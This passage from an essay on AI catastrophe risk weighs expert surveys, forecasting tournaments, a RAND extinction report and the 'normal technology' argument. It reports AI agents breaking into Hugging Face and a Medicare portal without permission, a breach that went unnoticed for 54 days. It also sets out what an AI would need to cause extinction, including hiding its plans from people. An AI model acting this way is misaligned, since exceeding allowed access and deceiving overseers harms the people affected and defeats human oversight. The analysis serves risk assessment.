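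Multiplying failure rates can make safeguards look more reliable together than they are, just as it understates how often two AI providers with a shared weakness are down at the same time. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, multiplying gives a 0.1% chance that all three fail together. But if half of each safeguard's failures come from the same faulty monitoring software, all three fail together about 5% of the time.

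*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point about outcomes. A planner can't multiply the chances of avoiding extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment, because the three can overlap and have common causes. The paper's own formula for existential risk keeps the sudden and gradual routes apart:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here *E* is a permanent loss of one of these kinds, *C* is a catastrophe of a specified size, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding permanent loss if that catastrophe happens. With invented figures of 20% for *C*, 95% for *Q* and 2% for permanent loss without a catastrophe, the probability of *E* is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.02, or 3%. In this example, gradual permanent loss accounts for two-thirds of the existential risk, even though a sudden catastrophe is ten times as likely.

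### What 272 experts expected by 2030

Saeri and colleagues carried out the Delphi study mentioned earlier in three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. They did this once for a future with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a future with "pragmatic" measures. In the first, the average chance of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These five had the highest average severity:

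| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

With pragmatic measures, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, but only five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

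The estimates for the individual risks don't show that a catastrophe is almost certain, because the combined chance depends on how much the risks overlap. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. With the higher figures in the table, it would be over 90%. If they overlapped completely, so that the smaller risks led to catastrophe only when the largest did, the chance could be as low as 21.5%. The study didn't include a question about the combined chance, and its authors warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

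Some of the listed risks overlap. The researchers acknowledge that an AI system helping somebody make a bioweapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. Competition between developers is mostly a cause of other risks, because it leads companies to release unsafe products. So if the individual estimates were right, the combined figure would probably be well below 90%. But even 21.5% would be a very high chance of catastrophe in five years.

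### How far to trust the experts' figures

One reason the individual estimates may be too high is that the $100 billion threshold is only about 0.1% of the world's yearly output. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005. The experts gave one estimate for the whole five-year period, so some may have counted fraud that cost $20 billion a year. The researchers had first set the threshold at $10 billion and raised it because some risks already seemed to exceed that. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion now doesn't fit any level.

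The panel may also have been unusually worried. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, of whom 163 took part, and others put themselves forward. People who think AI is dangerous have more reason to study it and to fill in a long survey about it. The experts rated only the risks in their own fields, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, although people elsewhere may be more exposed to some of the harms.

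The published figures are averages, so a few extreme answers can raise them a lot. If nine experts say 5% and one says 95%, the average is 14%. The study's experts disagreed most in this part of the scale. The confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not whether such experts are right.

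The two futures were vague as well. The researchers described pragmatic measures only as "cost-effective efforts" by governments and organizations, because they feared a more specific description would steer the answers. One expert may have imagined a few company policies and another a strict licensing law. The nine-point fall for weapons and cyberattacks therefore suggests that experts think some measures would help, but it doesn't show which ones a government should adopt.

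The ranking is therefore probably more reliable than the percentages, though none of this shows that the risks are small. The ranking put weapons and dangerous capabilities near the top and gave every risk a lower score with new measures.

### Forecasters and the gap between groups

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, asked similar questions in a tournament in 2022. It included *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events over months or a few years, as well as specialists in AI and other risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) reported these median estimates in *Forecasting Existential Risks*:

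| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The highest figure in the Delphi study is about 60 times the AI experts' estimate for 2030. Much of the difference must come from the definitions, since the tournament's threshold was the death of 10% of humanity, or 800 million people, while the Delphi study's was one million deaths or a large financial loss. The tournament also used medians, which a few very high answers hardly affect, and took place before ChatGPT was released.

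Everyone in the tournament used the same definitions, but the AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups discussed their reasons for months, and their estimates barely converged. The experts may know things that superforecasters don't, or they may have chosen their field because they were already worried. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve fairly soon, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions.

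The institute checked some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts in 2025. The two groups had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by then. This is a good reason to distrust the low estimates a little, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because someone can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about how well people will cope with it.

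A later study by the institute was narrower and probably more useful. In 2025 the institute asked biosecurity experts to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Over five years, that would raise the chance from about 1.5% to 7%. Most of the experts had expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but a model had already reached it when the results came out. The experts also thought that safeguards on models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA could bring the yearly risk down to 0.4%.

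These forecasts assume that success on a written test would translate into real ability. The laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that it would for beginners, but the trial didn't include more skilled people.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the American research organization RAND, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) examined the most extreme outcome, human extinction. They studied nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate overheating of the planet. They found no scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, but they couldn't rule extinction out.

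People are hard to wipe out because they are numerous, widespread and adaptable. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 survivors. Nuclear war could kill enormous numbers of people, directly and through famine, but the researchers thought it unlikely to kill everyone. Heating the planet enough to cause extinction would require making huge quantities of very powerful greenhouse gases, and other people would probably notice the factories producing them.

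The RAND researchers concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the aim of doing so
- control over important physical systems
- the ability to persuade people to help or to hide its plans from them
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain its power supply and computers

The last item is a serious obstacle, because a system that killed its repair workers too early would soon stop working itself.

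This is a convincing reply to anyone who treats extinction as the natural result of a severe AI accident, but it doesn't answer the Delphi study, which sets a much lower threshold. A pandemic that killed 1% of humanity would leave more than 7.9 billion people alive, yet its 80 million deaths would be 80 times the Delphi threshold. The analysis also barely addresses the gradual route, in which people could permanently lose their influence without anyone dying.

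### The case that AI is a normal technology

The fullest argument against expecting a catastrophe is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They consider AI important enough to compare with electricity and the internet, but call it "normal" because they think people can stay in control of it without a technical breakthrough or drastic new laws.

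Their argument starts with the speed of adoption. A better model doesn't change a hospital until someone builds a useful product from it, the hospital buys it, and the staff change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange their buildings around them. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill. An American software company sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and an outside study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators cautious.

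Narayanan and Kapoor then separate intelligence from power. A system can be brilliant at planning and still have no way to act on its plans. They expect more and more human work to consist of setting tasks for AI and checking the results, with help from audits, automatic limits and the rule that a program should get only the access it needs. They expect companies to accept this oversight because uncontrolled systems are bad for business. Their example is self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records fell behind Waymo, which had a good one.

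For the same reason, they consider a takeover by a misaligned system speculative. Such a system would have to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone gave it an important one, and people would notice during those earlier jobs if it tended to misunderstand its instructions. They are also skeptical of numerical estimates of the chance of catastrophe, because there are no past cases or accepted theory to base them on.

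Narayanan and Kapoor take misuse more seriously but think developers are badly placed to prevent it. A developer can't tell from a request for a marketing email whether the user will add a malicious link to it. An email provider can scan for such links, so they want most defenses to be outside the model. For a biological attack, this would mean better disease surveillance and checks on DNA orders.

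Overall, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They prefer this to restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies, which they call nonproliferation. Restrictions become harder to enforce as models get cheaper, and they leave everyone dependent on a few suppliers. If one of those suppliers fails or somebody steals its model, people who relied on the restriction have no other protection. Resilience includes reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, funding defenders and giving them good tools. Most of these measures would be worthwhile even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the danger.

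### Replies, and what 2026 added

The events of 2026 weaken one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, the idea that people grant a system access once it has earned their trust. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal without permission, so their influence no longer depended only on what cautious institutions had decided to let them do. The British test results suggest that newer models can break into harder networks, at least where nobody is defending them.

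Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that these incidents support their remedy. Better isolation would have kept the agents inside their tests, and the Medicare portal's owner could have repaired its flaw. The year's many break-ins also caused little known damage, which is more reassuring than alarming about how severe such incidents can be, though the agents were not trying to cause as much harm as possible.

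People also have to notice a problem before they can switch a system off, and the Medicare breach went undetected for 54 days. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that stopping one system may not stop a process that has already spread to others, and that operators may be unwilling to switch off a system that runs an essential service. Slow adoption gives people time to keep alternatives ready, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

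The argument from slow adoption is weakest against gradual disempowerment, because that process could itself take decades. Kulveit and colleagues expect power to shift through many separate, sensible decisions to adopt AI. The dispute is over whether people will keep paying for human oversight when a rival saves money by dropping it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators and customers to punish the rival. That has worked fairly well for cars and aircraft, where a crash is obvious, but it may work less well for a government office that slowly stops responding to the people it serves.

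Not much else in the evidence changed in 2026:

- No new laboratory trial tested whether the latest models help people make pathogens.
- No AI incident stopped a vital service for long enough to test whether a country could recover.
- The studies of employment don't measure whether people are losing influence over companies or governments.
- RAND's obstacles to extinction remain, because breaking into a network doesn't enable an AI system to maintain power stations without people.

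Researchers can measure some of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, although they can't run an experiment on a catastrophe itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests estimating how often people detect a specified dangerous behavior in time, how often they then stop it, and how often they restore essential services after a disruption. A hospital could test the last of these by working for a day without its AI tools. It would learn which jobs its staff can no longer do without them, but not the probability of a catastrophe.
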